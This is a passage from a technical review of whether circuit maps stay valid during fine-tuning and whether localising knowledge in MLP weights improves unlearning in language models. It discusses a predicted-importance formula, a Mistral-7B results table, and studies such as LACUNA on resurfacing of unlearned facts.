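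This is limited evidence for such a general explanation, because it compares only one task of each kind and the differences are small. Random training had already reduced accuracy on induction to about 5%, which left little room for improvement. On biology, both restricted methods were close to 0.75, the forgetting score expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues report that results varied little across five random seeds, but they give no interval for each score, so a difference of 0.02 is hard to judge.

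### Larger circuits and later maps

Located training did outperform random training on arithmetic when the circuit was much larger. The best results came from circuits of 3,000 to 3,500 components, where accuracy was about 0.01 to 0.02 higher. But a circuit of this size includes nearly 80% of the model's components, so training it is close to training the whole model.

In a second exception, Chen and colleagues trained the whole model, found the circuit in the trained version, and used it to choose which components to train in the original. On arithmetic, this gave substantially better accuracy on both the target and the retained task. So the choice of components can matter, even though the circuit found before this training didn't identify the right ones. The method isn't practical, because it requires completing the training that the circuit is supposed to guide.

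In August 2026, three of the same authors proposed a way to predict the later map. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, briefly train the model on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate. The resulting change in the weights, Δθ, indicates the direction of training. If E(θ) is a component's estimated effect and S(θ) is the slope of that effect with respect to the weights, the predicted effect after K such steps is

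E_future ≈ E(θ) + ½ · [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

The formula averages the slopes at the start and the predicted end. Suppose a component's effect is w² for a single weight w, which training will move from 1 to 2. The slopes at these two points are 2 and 4, so the prediction is 1 + ½ · (2 + 4) · 1 = 4, which is correct. Using only the first slope would give 3. The method assumes that training continues in a straight line. The right distance along that line is unknown, so the method averages the predictions for ten values of K, which sets the distance.

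The follow-up includes another comparison with random selection. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy after training. "Weights" means training only the top 20% of individual weights, and "matrices" means giving more trainable capacity to higher-ranked matrices.

| Basis for selection | Logic, weights | Arithmetic, weights | Logic, matrices | Arithmetic, matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (train everything) | 69.3 | 15.7 | 99.7 | 71.8 |
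| Random | 88.3 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 76.4 |
| Original model | 87.5 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| Model after the brief training | 92.8 | 87.2 | 99.96 | 99.6 |
| Predicted future model | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 |

Here, selection based on the original model beats random selection on arithmetic by 12 points for weights and 7 for matrices, which qualifies the earlier result. The experiments differ in several ways, including the arithmetic questions and whether the training loss includes a retained task, so it isn't clear which difference matters. An old map can evidently still help, though less than a newer one.

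The follow-up also found that, on four tasks, the 50 most important matrices in the original model included only 18% to 24% of the top 50 in the fully trained one. This is still far more than chance would give among thousands of matrices. The predicted maps included 28% to 36%. Since even these maps missed most of the top 50, good performance doesn't seem to require finding the same components that full training would use.

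### What this means for gate-guided editing

These results weaken the case for planning a whole training run from one set of gate labels. CLUE's selection of conflict neurons is especially likely to be out of date when it is used, because CLUE makes it before the first stage of training but trains those neurons only in the second. An engineer could repeat the circuit search and solve the formula again between stages.

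Gates also showed no clear advantage for teaching a skill. In the follow-up's comparison of methods, CLUE reached 52.8% on arithmetic, slightly below the 55.8% from ranking weights in the original model without gates. FLU, a method from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) that uses components linked to specific interpretable mechanisms to guide edits, reached 87.2%. On logic, CLUE scored 90.5%, slightly above the plain ranking's 87.5%. These methods differ in more than their use of gates, and CLUE was designed for unlearning, so the scores are weak evidence of how well gates would guide the removal of a capability.

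The new prediction method forecasts the importance of single components, not the relations between them, so it doesn't show whether a map of gates stays valid during training. A direct test would label the same edges before and after training and count how many change type. Labelling the edges twice before training, with different samples of data, would show how many changes to expect from noise alone.

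### Knowledge held in MLP blocks

*Navigating by Old Maps* suggests that maps of factual knowledge are the most likely to stay valid, since MLP circuits change less during training. But even a map that stays accurate may not improve unlearning. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. An MLP block's output is a sum of value vectors, one for each neuron, weighted by the neurons' activations. Training a random 10% of these vectors gave a better balance of forgetting and retention than training the 10% chosen by any of three localisation methods.

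To be certain where the facts were stored, they then taught the models a set of facts by training only a random 10% of the value vectors. They tried to unlearn those facts by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, the choice of vectors never made a significant difference (every p-value was above 0.3).

This is partly because an MLP block adds up the contributions of its vectors. Suppose the vectors that hold a fact contribute 3 to some output and the rest contribute 2, for a total of 5. A model that never learned the fact would produce 2. Training can reach 2 by reducing the first contribution to 0 or by changing the second to −1, but in the second case the fact is still stored and the other vectors cancel its effect.

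Standard tests of forgetting can't distinguish these cases, but later training might, by disturbing the cancellation. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained two OLMo models to store personal details of invented people in known weights, assigning each of six groups of people to a separate 5% of the weights eligible for this training. They then checked whether unlearning changed the right weights more than others. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, where 0.5 means no ability to target the right weights.

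They compared these methods with simple gradient-based unlearning confined to the correct weights, which made the model forget the addresses well and kept the other information. To see whether forgotten addresses would resurface, they trained each model on other people's details and prompted it repeatedly. The model leaked the fewest addresses after unlearning in the correct weights, but for phone and driver's licence numbers this method was no more resistant than the best existing one.

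The choice of which weights to edit may therefore matter more for whether knowledge stays removed than for whether it seems removed at first. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the knowledge resurfaces, and the main comparison by Boglioni and colleagues lacks a control that restricts the same unlearning method to an equal number of random weights. Combining the two designs would show whether removal lasts because the edit targets the correct weights or simply because it changes only some of them. Both studies also planted the knowledge in a chosen part of the model, whereas ordinary training may spread it more widely.
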